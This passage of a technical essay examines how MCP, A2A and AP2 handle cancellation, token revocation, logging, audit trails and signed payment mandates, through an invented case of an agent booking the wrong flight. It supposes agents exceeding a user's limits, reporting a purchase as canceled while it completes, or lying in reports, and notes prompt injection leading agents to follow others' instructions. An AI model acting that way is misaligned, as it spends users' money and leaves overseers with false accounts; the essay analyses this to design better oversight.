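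The specification describes the disconnect as "unambiguous". It does identify the request, since each request has its own stream, but it doesn't show why the stream closed. All of these look much the same to the booking server:

- Ana pressed stop, and the travel agent closed the stream.
- The travel agent got tired of waiting, in the sense that its time limit ran out. Under Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation*, clients SHOULD set such limits and cancel when they expire, which over HTTP also means closing the stream.
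- The travel agent's program crashed.
- A fault in the network or in a proxy cut the connection.

The old notification had an optional field for a reason, whereas closing a stream conveys none. Low-level network signals sometimes hint at why a stream closed, but a proxy can hide them and MCP assigns them no meaning. An entry such as "client canceled" in the airline's log is therefore poor evidence that Ana changed her mind. The server also may not detect a broken connection until it next tries to send something, and by then it may have issued the ticket.

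The new rule does prevent work that nobody will use. aramesh7's bug report, *Request handlers not cancelled when transport connection closes unexpectedly*, describes server software that kept running requests after the client had disconnected, which wasted computing and calls to outside services. Stopping is clearly better for a fare search, but during a purchase the rule treats a brief network fault as a request to abandon it.

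The same disconnect should leave the work running under the 2025-11-25 revision and stop it under 2026-07-28. The older behavior will probably remain common for some time because, according to MCP's guide to its TypeScript software, the new major version still uses the 2025-era protocol unless a developer opts in to the 2026 revision.

### Lost requests and second tickets

The 2026 revision also removes resumable streams. If a response stream breaks, the request is lost, and under the Model Context Protocol list of changes the client MUST re-issue it as a new request with a new request ID. This is harmless for a search, but a purchase could go as follows:

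1. The travel agent sends request 7, which calls `book_flight`.
2. The booking server issues the ticket.
3. The connection breaks before the result arrives.
4. The travel agent sends the same call as request 8.
5. The booking server issues a second ticket.

Request 8 does not refer to request 7. The server has to treat the broken connection as a cancellation, but the first ticket already exists. Read literally, the rule requires the client to repeat the purchase. A more sensible reading is that the client must use a new request number if it still wants a result. A careful travel agent would check Ana's bookings before trying again. The list of changes makes no exception for calls with side effects or for requests that the client canceled on purpose.

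Payment systems often solve this problem with an idempotency key. The client creates one identifier per purchase and sends it with every attempt, and the server returns the first result if it receives the same identifier again. MCP doesn't seem to define a standard field for this, so the airline's developers would have to think of adding one to their own tool, or of using the explicit handles that MCP recommends as a replacement for sessions. With handles, the travel agent would first create a basket and receive a `basket_id`, then ask to buy that basket. If the request arrived twice, the server could detect that it had already sold the basket.

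### Canceling a long-running task

If a booking takes a while, the airline can use the Tasks extension, a reworked version of the experimental feature in Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* (2025). Under *Tasks*, the server answers the tool call with a task identifier, and the client checks progress with `tasks/get`. The client declares that it supports the extension, but the server decides which calls become tasks. That decision also determines how the travel agent has to cancel, because a task requires `tasks/cancel` and clients MUST NOT use the older notification.

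The server MUST acknowledge a valid cancel request with an empty result, but it doesn't have to stop the work. The task may stay in the state `working` after the acknowledgement and later become `completed`. The client MAY delete everything it has stored about the task as soon as it sends the request, and it doesn't have to check the outcome. A travel agent that does this conforms to the extension but could have no record that Ana owns a ticket.

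Chang and McCaffrey (2026), in *Tasks Extension*, explain why the reply is empty. In the November 2025 version, `tasks/cancel` returned the task's state right after the attempt. But in many systems a separate program decides later whether to honor the cancellation, so the returned state would often repeat what the next status check showed. The change makes sense as engineering, but for Ana it means that the outcome is available through `tasks/get` and nobody is required to check it. The extension still gives better evidence than a closed stream, because the client can retrieve the outcome after canceling, at least until the server deletes the task.

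The redesign also removed `tasks/list`, which had let a client list its tasks. To support it safely, a server has to know which tasks belong to which caller, or it could show one customer another customer's tasks. Chang and McCaffrey point out that many servers can't determine this, and that the removal of sessions took away the obvious substitute.

Without a list of tasks, a client that loses a task's identifier has no standard way to find and stop the task. If the travel agent crashed while fifty bookings were running, its operator could cancel only those whose identifiers the agent had saved. Clients SHOULD save task identifiers in durable storage, but this isn't required.

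The identifier may also determine who can cancel. A server MAY treat it as a bearer token, which gives access to whoever presents it, so servers MUST make identifiers hard to guess. Chang and McCaffrey's proposal also requires servers to authenticate and authorize every task request. The security section of the extension's page doesn't repeat that requirement, so a developer who read only that page could miss it.

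### Canceling a task in A2A

Cancel Task is one of the core operations that all A2A implementations must support. The request contains the task's identifier and optional metadata, which could hold a reason for the cancellation. The agent attempts to cancel the task and returns its updated state. The attempt can fail, for example if the work has already finished or the agent doesn't support cancellation at that stage.

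If the travel agent's task is already in a final state (completed, failed, canceled or rejected), the assistant gets a `TaskNotCancelableError`. It can then retrieve the task to see whether it contains a ticket. A task in a final state accepts no further messages, so if Ana wants a correction, her assistant has to open a new task.

A2A lets the travel agent's server decide who has access to a task and doesn't reserve cancellation for the originator. A caller without access gets the same error as for a task that doesn't exist. Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1*, a reference for an earlier version of the protocol, lists the same OAuth scopes for canceling a task as for sending a message. Under that version, the token that let an assistant start a task also has the right scope to cancel it. Ana isn't a party to the exchange, so if her assistant's operator is offline, A2A gives her no way to reach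 the travel agent.

Unlike MCP, A2A has kept its operation for listing tasks, so after a crash the assistant can find its unfinished tasks and cancel them one at a time.

A2A's description of Cancel Task does not require an agent to cancel work it has passed on. The travel agent could stop its own planning, mark the task as canceled and let its call to the airline continue. The assistant couldn't detect this, since A2A treats the travel agent's tools as private. MCP has a similar gap. A server that receives a cancellation SHOULD free "associated resources". These might include a call to another company's fare service, but the cancellation rules don't mention such calls.

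The Model Context Protocol library for C# signals the tool's code when a client calls `tasks/cancel`, but the tool's developer still has to write the code that acts on the signal and contacts the next company.

### Ana cancels at 40 seconds

A timeline with invented numbers shows how little time the companies have:

| Seconds after Ana's instruction | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 | The airline's authorization server issues the travel agent a token that lasts 30 minutes |
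| 35 | The travel agent calls `book_flight` |
| 40 | Ana presses stop |
| 41 | The assistant's cancel request reaches the travel agent |
| 42 | A cancellation from the travel agent could reach the booking server |
| 43 | The booking server issues the ticket, unless it has stopped |
| 1,830 | The token expires |

These are the messages that could travel between the parties after Ana presses stop:

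| From | To | What arrives | What the receiver has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Assistant | A click in the app | Neither protocol covers this step |
| Assistant | Travel agent | A2A's Cancel Task, at 41 seconds | Attempt to cancel, then return the task or an error |
| Travel agent | Booking server, MCP 2025-11-25 | `notifications/cancelled`, at 42 if the travel agent sends it | Nothing is mandatory. The server SHOULD stop |
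| Travel agent | Booking server, MCP 2026-07-28 | A closed stream, at 42 if the travel agent closes it | Treat it as cancellation. Stopping is a SHOULD |
| Travel agent | Booking server, Tasks extension | `tasks/cancel`, at 42 if the travel agent sends it | Acknowledge it |
| Any party | Authorization server | Nothing, as part of cancellation | The token stays valid |

If the travel agent passes the cancellation on and the booking server stops, Ana has no ticket. For that to happen, both companies have to do more than the protocols require, within about two seconds.

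Suppose instead that the travel agent marks its task as canceled at 41 seconds but leaves the call to the airline running, and the airline issues the ticket at 43 seconds. By then the assistant has already received the final state `canceled`, and any stream it was using to follow the task MUST close when the task reaches that state. Ana's screen shows her booking as canceled, and she may find out about the ticket from her card statement.

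In a third case, the travel agent closes its stream at 42 seconds, but the booking server has already charged the card and can't stop safely. It issues the ticket at 43 seconds. Under MCP 2026-07-28, the server MUST NOT send any further messages about the request once the stream closes, so it can't return the ticket number. The travel agent might then report in good faith that it canceled the purchase. It could find the ticket only by making another call, for example with a tool that lists Ana's bookings. If the airline had used a task, `tasks/get` would show the completed purchase.

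In all three cases the token remains valid for another 1,790 seconds after Ana presses stop. If a faulty retry in the travel agent's software called `book_flight` again at 60 seconds, the booking server could accept the call as authorized.

### Withdrawing the permission

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (RFC 7009; Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines a standard way to end a token early. The client sends the token to the authorization server's revocation endpoint. The server checks that it issued the token to this client, then invalidates it. If the client also holds a refresh token, it should revoke that one, because the client could otherwise use it to obtain a new access token. Revoking a refresh token SHOULD also end the access tokens from the same grant, if the server supports revoking access tokens.

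In Ana's chain, the travel agent holds the token, so the travel agent has to make this request. The assistant can't, because the authorization server didn't issue the token to it. Ana may be able to withdraw access on a settings page in her airline account, if the airline has one, but she would have to know that the problem was there.

Revocation at 41 seconds wouldn't stop the ticket booking, because the booking server checked the token when the call arrived at 35 seconds. It would stop the faulty retry at 60 seconds only if the booking server checks the token's status with the authorization server. If the token is a signed document that the booking server verifies without contacting the authorization server, the booking server may keep accepting it until 1,830 seconds.

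Shared security signals address that delay. Under the OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework, one organization subscribes to signed notices from another about events such as a logout or a password change. The airline's authorization server could send a notice to the booking server, which would then refuse the token. The receiver decides how to respond, and both sides have to set up the subscription in advance. The airline could do this easily among its own systems, but including Ana's assistant and the travel company would require arrangements between separate companies.

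Neither MCP nor A2A seems to require RFC 7009 or shared signals. MCP's list of changes for 2026-07-28 includes several about authorization but none about token revocation. AGNTCY pointed out that A2A 1.0 does not define how permissions are revoked. MCP's main protection is its recommendation of short-lived tokens. If Ana's token had lasted 60 seconds instead of 30 minutes, it would have expired at 90 seconds, 50 seconds after she pressed stop. However, the travel agent would need new tokens more often, and it could use a refresh token to get them. AP2's mandates can also expire, which limits a purchase in a similar way.

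### Undoing a finished purchase

Neither protocol defines an undo operation. The airline could offer a tool called `cancel_booking`, but under MCP this is an ordinary tool call, with its own arguments and permission check. Whether Ana gets her money back depends on the fare rules and how she paid.

Database designers call such a step a compensating action, one that makes up for an earlier step that nobody can erase. MCP has no standard way to declare that `cancel_booking` compensates for `book_flight`. The travel agent's model has to infer this from the tools' names and descriptions, and it may miss a deadline or fee that the airline's developers left out of them.

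The order of the steps also matters, because the travel agent can't call `cancel_booking` for Ana once she has revoked its access. It would be better to cancel the request, check what happened, reverse the purchase if necessary and only then revoke the token. But if Ana suspects that somebody has stolen the token, she should revoke it at once and deal with the ticket through the airline. Neither protocol gives the assistant guidance on this choice.

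### Why cancellation is best effort

Implementers have a good reason not to promise that their servers can always stop. Suppose the booking server reserves a seat, charges Ana's card and then issues a ticket. If it stopped immediately after the charge, Ana would have paid 460 euros and have no ticket. It may be safer to finish the purchase and then reverse it. A developer might therefore have the tool check for cancellation before it charges the card and ignore the signal afterwards. A rule that every server MUST stop at once would cause harm in such cases, and many servers couldn't comply.

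A protocol could still require an honest account of what happened. After a cancel request, the booking server might have to return a report such as this one, whose fields are all invented:

```json
{"cancel_received_at": 42,
 "completed": ["reserve_seat", "charge_card", "issue_ticket"],
 "stopped": ["send_receipt"],
 "unknown": [],
 "undo_tool": "cancel_booking"}
```

The existing messages have little room for such a report. A canceled task in the Tasks extension has no result field, only an optional free-text status message. Over ordinary HTTP calls, the rule against further messages would prevent the report altogether, so the client would need a separate way to request it, as `tasks/get` provides for tasks.

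The travel agent would have to give the assistant a similar report, including whether it had passed the cancellation on. It wouldn't have to name the airline or reveal its tools, so the report would be compatible with A2A's treatment of agents as opaque. It would sometimes have to answer "unknown", for example if the airline didn't reply. That would still be better for Ana than `canceled`, because her assistant could keep checking while the airline might still take the ticket back. A dishonest agent could lie in the report, but the lie would be on record.

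## What gets recorded and whether events can be reconstructed

An honest report about a canceled purchase helps Ana later only if somebody stored it, can find it again and can show that nobody has changed it. Companies that run software keep several kinds of records, mostly for other reasons. A diagnostic log helps developers find faults. A distributed trace follows one request through several systems, usually to find out where it slowed down or failed. An audit record should let an outsider establish who did what, and with what permission. Typical practice looks like this:

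| | Diagnostic log | Distributed trace | Audit record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Finding faults | Following a request across systems | Settling later who did what |
| Author | The program, with messages its developers chose | Each system writes its own part | The party that acted, ideally with a second party as witness |
| Completeness | Depends on the level of detail the operator set | Often a sample of requests | Every relevant action |
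| Protection against alteration | Usually none | Usually none | Restricted access, and sometimes signatures or linked entries |
| Retention | Days or weeks | Days or weeks | Months or years, often set by law or contract |

An investigator will use whatever records exist, but a line missing from a diagnostic log proves very little if an engineer has trimmed the log to save disk space.

### MCP's logging feature

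MCP has a feature called logging, through which a server sends diagnostic messages to the client. While the airline's booking server works on the travel agent's call, it might send this (the contents are invented):

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "method": "notifications/message",
 "params": {"level": "notice", "logger": "booking",
            "data": {"note": "No seats left on 16 October",
                     "nearest": "2026-10-17"}}}
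```

This message would partly explain the Saturday ticket, but the travel agent may never receive it. Under Model Context Protocol's *Logging* (2026), the server MUST NOT send log messages about a request unless the client put a minimum level in that request's `_meta`. There are eight levels, from `debug` to `emergency`, and a client that asks for `warning` and above won't get a `notice`. Even when the client sets a level, sending messages is optional for the server and keeping them is optional for the client (both are MAY). The messages MUST NOT contain personal identifying information, so they couldn't name Ana.

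The feature was therefore never an audit record, and it now covers less time than it used to. In earlier versions, the client could set a log level with a separate `logging/setLevel` request, as an older Model Context Protocol draft describes. Version 2026-07-28 removed that request, and the server can now send a log message only on the response stream of the call it concerns, before the final result. If the airline discovers a problem after returning the ticket, it can't report the problem in a log message.

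The same version deprecates the whole feature. New implementations SHOULD NOT adopt it, and existing ones SHOULD move to one of two replacements. Local servers can write to `stderr`, the text channel programs use for errors and other messages. For structured records, the recommended replacement is OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for traces, logs and measurements. Model Context Protocol's *Logging*, a page for users of the project's PHP library, gives 28 July 2027 as the earliest removal date, so the release planned for March 2027 should still contain the feature.

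Van Gent (2026), in *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging*, argues that mature tools already do this job better, and that log messages and severity levels make every client and server harder to build. Deprecating logging seems right as a decision about diagnostics, but it has a side effect for Ana's chain. The old feature could carry the airline's messages to the travel company, and "Nothing in-protocol replaces it," according to the project's guide to its Python library (Model Context Protocol). The airline's OpenTelemetry data goes wherever the airline sends it, normally to its own monitoring system.

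### One trace across several systems

A trace consists of spans. Each span covers one operation, such as a tool call, and has an identifier, a start, an end and usually a parent, the span that caused it. To continue a trace in another system, the caller sends along a short text called `traceparent`. The MCP specification has this example:

`00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-00f067aa0ba902b7-01`

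| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `00` | Version of the format |
| The next 32 characters | Trace ID, which stays the same for the whole trace |
| The next 16 characters | ID of the caller's span, which becomes the parent |
| `01` | A flag, here meaning that the caller may have recorded its own span |

Version 2026-07-28 reserves three names in `_meta` for trace context: `traceparent`, `tracestate` for data specific to a monitoring product, and `baggage` for values that applications add. Several implementations already used these names, but the Model Context Protocol proposal specifies them because records would not match if one developer used `traceparent` and another put a prefix in front of it. According to the Model Context Protocol release-candidate post, fixed names allow a trace to start in a host application, pass through the client and the server to whatever the server calls next, and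 appear as a single tree.

That is a real gain for an investigator. But the rule in the Model Context Protocol overview concerns only the format of these values "when present". Several other things have to go right before the tree exists:

- The client has to send the trace context, and each server has to pass it on to the systems it calls.
- Each company has to record its spans. Kludex (2026), a developer of MCP's Python library, added tracing to it in a form that records nothing until the user configures a place to send the data.
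- The companies have to keep the same traces. Operators often store only a sample. If three companies each kept a random tenth, all three would hold the same trace for one request in a thousand. They can avoid this by following the caller's flag.
- The companies have to share what they recorded. Ana's assistant, the travel company and the airline probably use separate monitoring systems, so at first each sees only its own branch.

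The web standard behind `traceparent` also allows a company's outer gateway to replace an incoming trace ID with a new one, which protects the company from data that outsiders control. If the airline does this and doesn't log both IDs, the trace can't be followed into its systems.

Trace context could also carry a reference to the originator. Kube Agentic Networking's *Observability*, a proposal from a project for the Kubernetes server software, puts two identifiers into `baggage`, one for the agent and one, obfuscated if necessary, for the user who delegated authority. A pseudonym for Ana's task would fit there. But baggage is unsigned, so any company that relays it can change or delete it, and the identifiers' names are a convention of that project rather than part of MCP or A2A.

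### Matching MCP calls without sessions

Under the 2025-11-25 version of the Model Context Protocol, a sender could not use the same request number twice in one session. If the airline had issued a session identifier, that identifier and request number 7 together identified one call by the travel agent. Version 2026-07-28 has neither sessions nor unique request numbers, so the airline's log may contain thousands of calls numbered 7.

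Investigators have lost less from the removal of sessions than this suggests. Vaswani (2026), in *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28*, points out that implementers could already choose whether to issue a session identifier. Alexander (2026), who proposed the removal, observes in *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* that after more than a year sessions still had no consistent meaning across clients. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, a session on a local server lasted as long as the process. One session could therefore cover both Ana's booking and a stranger's, and an investigator who treated it as one conversation would have mixed them up.

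| To match | Version 2025-11-25 | Version 2026-07-28 |
|---|---|---|
| One call in two companies' logs | Session identifier and request number, if the server issued an identifier | Trace and span IDs, if both companies recorded them |
| Several calls for one piece of work | Session identifier, roughly | Trace ID, or a handle such as `basket_id` |
| A web page shown to the user and the call it belongs to | `elicitationId` | The server's own identifier in `requestState` |

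A handle has some advantages as evidence. It is an ordinary tool argument, so it appears in any log at either company that includes arguments, and it outlasts a dropped connection. But the airline has to design it, and Ana's assistant won't receive it unless the travel agent passes it on.

Two other changes in the revision make the airline's own log easier to read. A server may now question the user only while it is processing a client's request, so every question belongs to some call. Every HTTP request must also repeat its method in the headers, along with the tool's name if it is a tool call. A server that reads the body MUST check that these headers match it. One reason given in the proposal for the headers is that monitoring tools had a limited view of MCP traffic. A gateway in front of the booking server can now log `tools/call` and `book_flight` without opening the message. This gives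 the airline a second record, separate from the booking software, although the date and fare stay in the body unless the airline marks those arguments to be copied into headers too.

### A2A's identifiers and its advice on logging

In A2A, the assistant and the travel agent share a task identifier. A2A also has a context identifier, which groups related tasks and messages. If the assistant opens a second task to correct the Saturday ticket, both tasks can have the same context identifier, so an investigator can find them together.

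Neither identifier reaches the airline automatically, because MCP has no field for an A2A task. The travel company has to record which task led to which tool call, or rely on a trace ID. A2A's enterprise guide puts trace context in HTTP headers, whereas MCP puts it in `_meta`, so the travel agent's software has to copy it from one to the other. If the agent queues Ana's task for another process to pick up later, the software must also store the trace ID with the task.

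The June 2025 edition of that guide, from A2A Protocol, has most of what A2A offers on records:

| Subject | Advice | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing | Clients and servers take part in distributed tracing and pass on trace context | SHOULD |
| Logging | Detailed logs on both sides, with task, session and correlation identifiers and trace context | "should", in lower case |
| Audit trails | A record of task creation, critical state changes and agents' actions, above all sensitive or high-impact ones | A plain instruction, without a keyword |

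Ana's purchase would surely count as an action worth auditing. But the guide doesn't specify a format, a retention period or any protection against alteration, so two companies could follow it and produce logs that are hard to compare. A travel company that kept no audit trail would be ignoring good advice but not violating a MUST requirement. I therefore classify audit records in A2A as left to implementers.

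A2A's Traceability extension goes slightly further. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) lists it as one of four official example extensions and describes it as adding correlation identifiers for distributed tracing. The extension does not define tamper-evident logs or a way to replay events.

### Opaque execution

A2A treats agents as opaque, which limits what anyone can learn from these identifiers. If the assistant's operator asks how task t5520 ended in a Saturday ticket, the travel agent can return only a state and an artifact and still conform to the protocol. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics*, recognize that opacity appeals to companies that want to delegate work without exposing their prompts and tools. They also think it makes it harder to debug failures, verify work and assign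 liability, and that production use will need richer audit trails than A2A guarantees.

Opacity limits what an agent has to disclose to its caller, but the travel company can still keep complete records for itself. It could log every prompt and tool call, give the assistant none of it, and hand it to a court or an auditor later. The companies can also share a trace ID, keep their spans private, and compare them only if there is a dispute. Opacity is therefore compatible with good evidence, but it leaves Ana dependent on records that she can't inspect and that A2A didn't require the travel company to make.

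### The log lines for one ticket

Suppose that everybody kept good records. The travel agent used a token from Ana's login, and the assistant's operator, the travel company and the airline all stored the trace ID. Their logs might contain the following lines (all values are invented, and real trace IDs are longer):

```text
ASSISTANT'S OPERATOR
11:34:30 chat=c81 user=ana text="Lisbon, Friday 16 October, under 400 euros"
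11:34:33 a2a-send to=travel.example trace=7c1e span=a1
         text="Berlin-Lisbon, Friday 16 October, under 400 euros"
11:34:34 a2a-reply task=t5520 state=submitted
11:35:14 a2a-reply task=t5520 state=completed ticket=K7Q2

TRAVEL COMPANY
11:34:34 a2a-received from=assistant task=t5520 trace=7c1e parent=a1
         text="Berlin-Lisbon, Friday 16 October, under 400 euros"
11:35:05 mcp-send id=7 tool=book_flight date=2026-10-17 fare_eur=460
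         task=t5520 trace=7c1e span=b2
11:35:13 mcp-result id=7 ticket=K7Q2

AIRLINE
11:35:02 mcp-received id=7 client=travel-agent/3.2 account=ana
         tool=book_flight date=2026-10-17 fare_eur=460
         trace=7c1e parent=b2
11:35:06 charge=ch338 amount_eur=460
11:35:10 ticket=K7Q2 issued

PAYMENT PROVIDER
11:35:09 charge=ch338 merchant=airline amount_eur=460 approved
```

According to these times, the airline received the call three seconds before the travel company sent it, because the airline's clock is slow. The order is still clear, since the airline's line lists the travel company's span, `b2`, as its parent. The payment provider's line has no trace ID, but it can be matched to the airline's by the charge number they share.

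| Question | What the logs show together |
|---|---|
| Who started it? | Ana. The trace ID connects her instruction to the airline's sale |
| What permission reached each party? | "Friday" and "under 400 euros" reached the travel company. The airline's line has no sign of either |
| Could anybody have stopped it? | There were about 43 seconds to do so, and no log contains a cancel request |
| What happened? | The travel agent received a request for Friday and asked the airline for Saturday, at 60 euros over the limit |

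No single company could have filled in this table from its own log. The airline, for example, would see only a customer's account, an approved agent and a successful sale.

The logs don't record why the travel agent chose Saturday. Its model may have misread the date, or it may have found no seats on Friday and accepted Saturday as a substitute. These faults would need different remedies. To tell which occurred, an investigator would need the model's input and output text, which neither protocol requires the travel company to keep.

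### When a record is missing or altered

The answers depend on every company keeping its lines and leaving them alone. Here is what happens if one of them doesn't:

| Change to the records | What the others still show | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's operator keeps no log | The travel company's copy of the request for Friday | What Ana typed |
| The travel company keeps no log | A request for Friday went in, and a call for Saturday came out | Whether its agent made the mistake or first gave the work to another agent |
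| The airline keeps no log | The travel company's record of its call, and the charge | Which account and token the airline accepted |
| The travel company changes its copy of the request to "any day" | Two copies of one message that differ | Which company changed its copy |
| The assistant passed on "Saturday" by mistake, and its operator changes Ana's words to match | Records that all agree on Saturday | Whether Ana ever asked for Friday |

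When one company sends a message to another, each has a copy. If either company later changes its copy, an investigator will notice that the two differ, even if they can't tell who made the change. Ana's own instruction is easier to change without detection, because the operator may hold the only copy.

A signature from the assistant would help with the fourth case, but A2A 1.0 messages have no place for one. AIP's completion blocks and AP2's mandates, however, provide signed statements about parts of a transaction.

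A company can also make changes to its own log detectable with a hash chain. Each entry includes a hash computed from its own text and the previous hash:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

If somebody edits the entry for 11:35:05, its hash changes and so does every later one. On its own, this is weak protection against the company, which can recompute the chain from that point on. It becomes useful when the company regularly gives the latest hash to an outsider, such as an auditor, because the recomputed chain will no longer match the hash the outsider holds. Even then, the chain can't reveal an event the company never logged or an entry that was false from the start.

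### Kang and Diponegoro's audit findings

In June 2026, Kang and Diponegoro assessed the audit provisions of MCP, A2A and three other designs. They checked each specification against six requirements and rated each requirement as supported, partial or absent. One requirement, audit and replay, is that the protocol must produce tamper-evident event logs from which someone can deterministically reconstruct how a decision was made.

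| Protocol | Audit and replay | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| MCP, version 2025-11-25 | Partial | Sessions keep state, and tool calls return structured responses with metadata. No tamper-evident log, hash chain or guarantee of replay |
| A2A 1.0.1 | Absent | The Traceability extension adds correlation identifiers, but no tamper-evident log or replay |

Kang and Diponegoro made these ratings to assess whether groups of agents could govern themselves, which is a somewhat different question from Ana's. Their other requirements include voting and the preservation of dissent. A protocol could record one purchase well enough even if it failed to record how five agents reached a collective decision.

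MCP's "partial" rating is also out of date. It was based on sessions and structured responses, and version 2026-07-28 removed sessions but kept structured responses. I'm not convinced that the two protocols ever deserved different ratings, because an A2A task with an identifier, a series of states and an artifact is at least as good a starting point for an audit as a tool result. The finding that neither protocol requires anyone to keep a log that would reveal tampering still holds.

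Deterministic reconstruction is a demanding standard for language models because the same prompt can produce different answers. Rerunning the travel agent might well yield a Friday ticket, so an investigator needs a stored copy of what the model received and returned. The two researchers acknowledge that companies can build this kind of record-keeping on top of a protocol, and they mention Amazon's AgentCore, a hosting service for agents that has its own audit logs. Their proposed audit event is signed with an HMAC, so anyone able to verify the signature could also forge it, as with macaroons.

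### Record-keeping under the EU AI Act

If the protocols don't make companies keep records, the law sometimes does. The EU's AI Act has duties for high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many systems for hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement. Three articles concern logs:

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The provider, who develops the system or puts its name on it | The system must technically allow automatic recording of events throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it operates |
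| 19 | The provider | Keep the automatically generated logs that are under its control |
| 26 | The deployer, who uses the system under its own authority | Keep the automatically generated logs that are under its control |

Under Articles 19 and 26, the retention period must suit the system's purpose and last at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

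None of this applies yet. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery. An agent that books a holiday flight is probably not high-risk, so Ana couldn't rely on these articles even in 2029.

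If an employer uses an agent to screen job applicants and the agent fetches their files over MCP, the agent's developer is the provider and the employer is the deployer. MCP is neither, because it is a published specification for messages that nobody markets as an AI system or uses to rank applicants. The duties fall on the companies that can switch logging on, choose what to store and pay for the storage. If the developer relied on MCP's logging feature to comply, the logs would be empty whenever the client didn't request log messages.

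Because the duty applies to whoever controls a log, each company is responsible only for the logs in its own systems. The three articles don't require a shared identifier or a common format. If the screening agent passed part of its work to another company's agent over A2A, both companies could keep lawful logs that nobody can match to each other. If an applicant complains after eight months, one company may already have deleted its logs, since the minimum retention period is six months.

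## Signed purchase mandates in the Agent Payments Protocol

For payments, a protocol can do more than advise companies to keep logs, because several companies have to agree to a payment before any money moves. At present they assume that a person is making the purchase. When Ana buys a ticket on an airline's website, she sees the price, clicks "buy" and perhaps confirms the charge in her bank's app, and the airline and the bank treat this as her approval. If the travel agent places the order, the bank sees a valid card and an amount, but can't tell whether Ana approved this purchase, the agent misread her request, or somebody else was controlling the agent.

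Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) on 16 September 2025. The 2025 AP2 specification addresses how to prove that a user authorised an agent to make a particular purchase, and who is accountable if the purchase is wrong. More than 60 merchants and financial institutions backed the protocol, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google’s Agent Payments Protocol provides a framework for AI to automate consumer* (2025). Weiss (2025), in *Google releases AI payments protocol that includes support for stablecoins*, lists the crypto exchange Coinbase and the software company Salesforce among the partners.

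AP2 has broad backing but little visible use so far. As of 28 July 2026, Lumar, a vendor of website-crawling tools, had found no verified production deployment by an outside company. The evidence about AP2 therefore comes from its text and from test systems.

### Versions, names and stewards

The 2025 text, version 0.1, described purchases made while the user is absent, but its roadmap left full support for them to a later version. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) dates version 0.2 to April 2026 and lists its main additions as user-absent purchases and defenses against the reuse of old mandates. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists version 0.2 as the current version.

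According to its front page, AP2 is now at version 0.2, and Google has donated it to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys. Two FIDO working groups, one for agent authentication and one for payments, now develop the standard, but the latest text is still in the project's public code repository.

Version 0.2 also renamed and rearranged the mandates:

| Version 0.1 (2025) | Version 0.2 (2026) | What changed |
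|---|---|---|
| Intent Mandate | Open Checkout Mandate and open Payment Mandate | Typed constraints replace a description in plain words |
| Cart Mandate | Closed Checkout Mandate | The merchant signs the basket first, and the mandate contains that signed basket and its hash |
| Payment Mandate | Closed Payment Mandate | Payee, amount and payment instrument are now required fields |

A closed mandate authorizes one specific purchase. An open mandate sets conditions for a purchase that the agent has yet to find.

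### The three mandates of 2025

| | Intent Mandate | Cart Mandate | Payment Mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who creates it | The shopping agent | The merchant | The shopping agent |
| Who signs it | The user, typically with a key held in her device's hardware | The merchant, then the user with the same kind of key | The user's device, when she confirms the purchase |
| What it holds | Payer and payee, permitted payment methods, what to buy, the agent's understanding of the request, an expiry time | Payer and payee, one payment method, exact items, destination, price, any refund conditions | Total, payment token, and signals that an agent took part and whether the user was present |
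| Who checks it | The merchant, which may ask the user for more detail | The merchant, and an adjudicator if there is a dispute | The payment processor, and the bank or card network if it receives the mandate |

The bank or card network would normally learn that an agent was involved and whether Ana was present for the purchase. With her consent, network rules could require sharing more of the Cart or Intent Mandate, for example to prevent fraud. In a dispute, the merchant could submit the full mandates as evidence.

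The specification's samples don't quite match its text. According to the text, the user signs the Cart Mandate, but the sample contains only the merchant's signature and sets `user_signature_required` to false. The user's authorization appears in the sample Payment Mandate instead. In the accompanying flow, the user's device confirms both mandates together, so the approval may well cover the cart, but a developer can't tell from the samples exactly what the user signed. The sample Payment Mandate also has no field to signal the agent's involvement, although the text requires that signal.

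The Intent Mandate came closest to recording what Ana wanted. Its "prompt playback" field contained the agent's understanding of her request in plain language, so if the agent had misunderstood her limit, she would have had to notice before signing.

### How version 0.2 ties a payment to a basket

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines five roles. For Ana's flight, suppose the travel agent is the shopping agent and the airline is the merchant. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, holds her card details. A payment processor handles the charge for the airline. The trusted surface is the screen where Ana reads and approves a mandate. One company can fill several roles.

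The trusted surface MUST NOT rely on a language model, and every role MUST run its checks in deterministic code. AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which planted text leads a model to follow somebody else's instructions. It therefore treats every agent as a potential attacker, including Ana's own.

When the basket is ready, the airline signs it, and both closed mandates include a hash of the result:

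`checkout_hash` = `transaction_id` = H(basket signed by the airline)

If someone replaced a Friday ticket with a Saturday one after this point, the hash would change and the airline would have to refuse the mandate. The same hash links the payment to the basket, so a thief can't attach Ana's Payment Mandate to a different order.

| | Closed Checkout Mandate | Closed Payment Mandate |
|---|---|---|
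| Purpose | Shows the airline what the user or her agent agreed to buy | Shows how much to pay, to whom and from which card |
| Required contents | Mandate type, signed basket, hash of the basket | Mandate type, the same hash, payee, amount, payment instrument |
| Optional contents | Creation and expiry times | Creation and expiry times, payment date, risk data, payment initiation provider |
| Who receives it | The airline | The credential provider, the payment processor and, where applicable, the card network |

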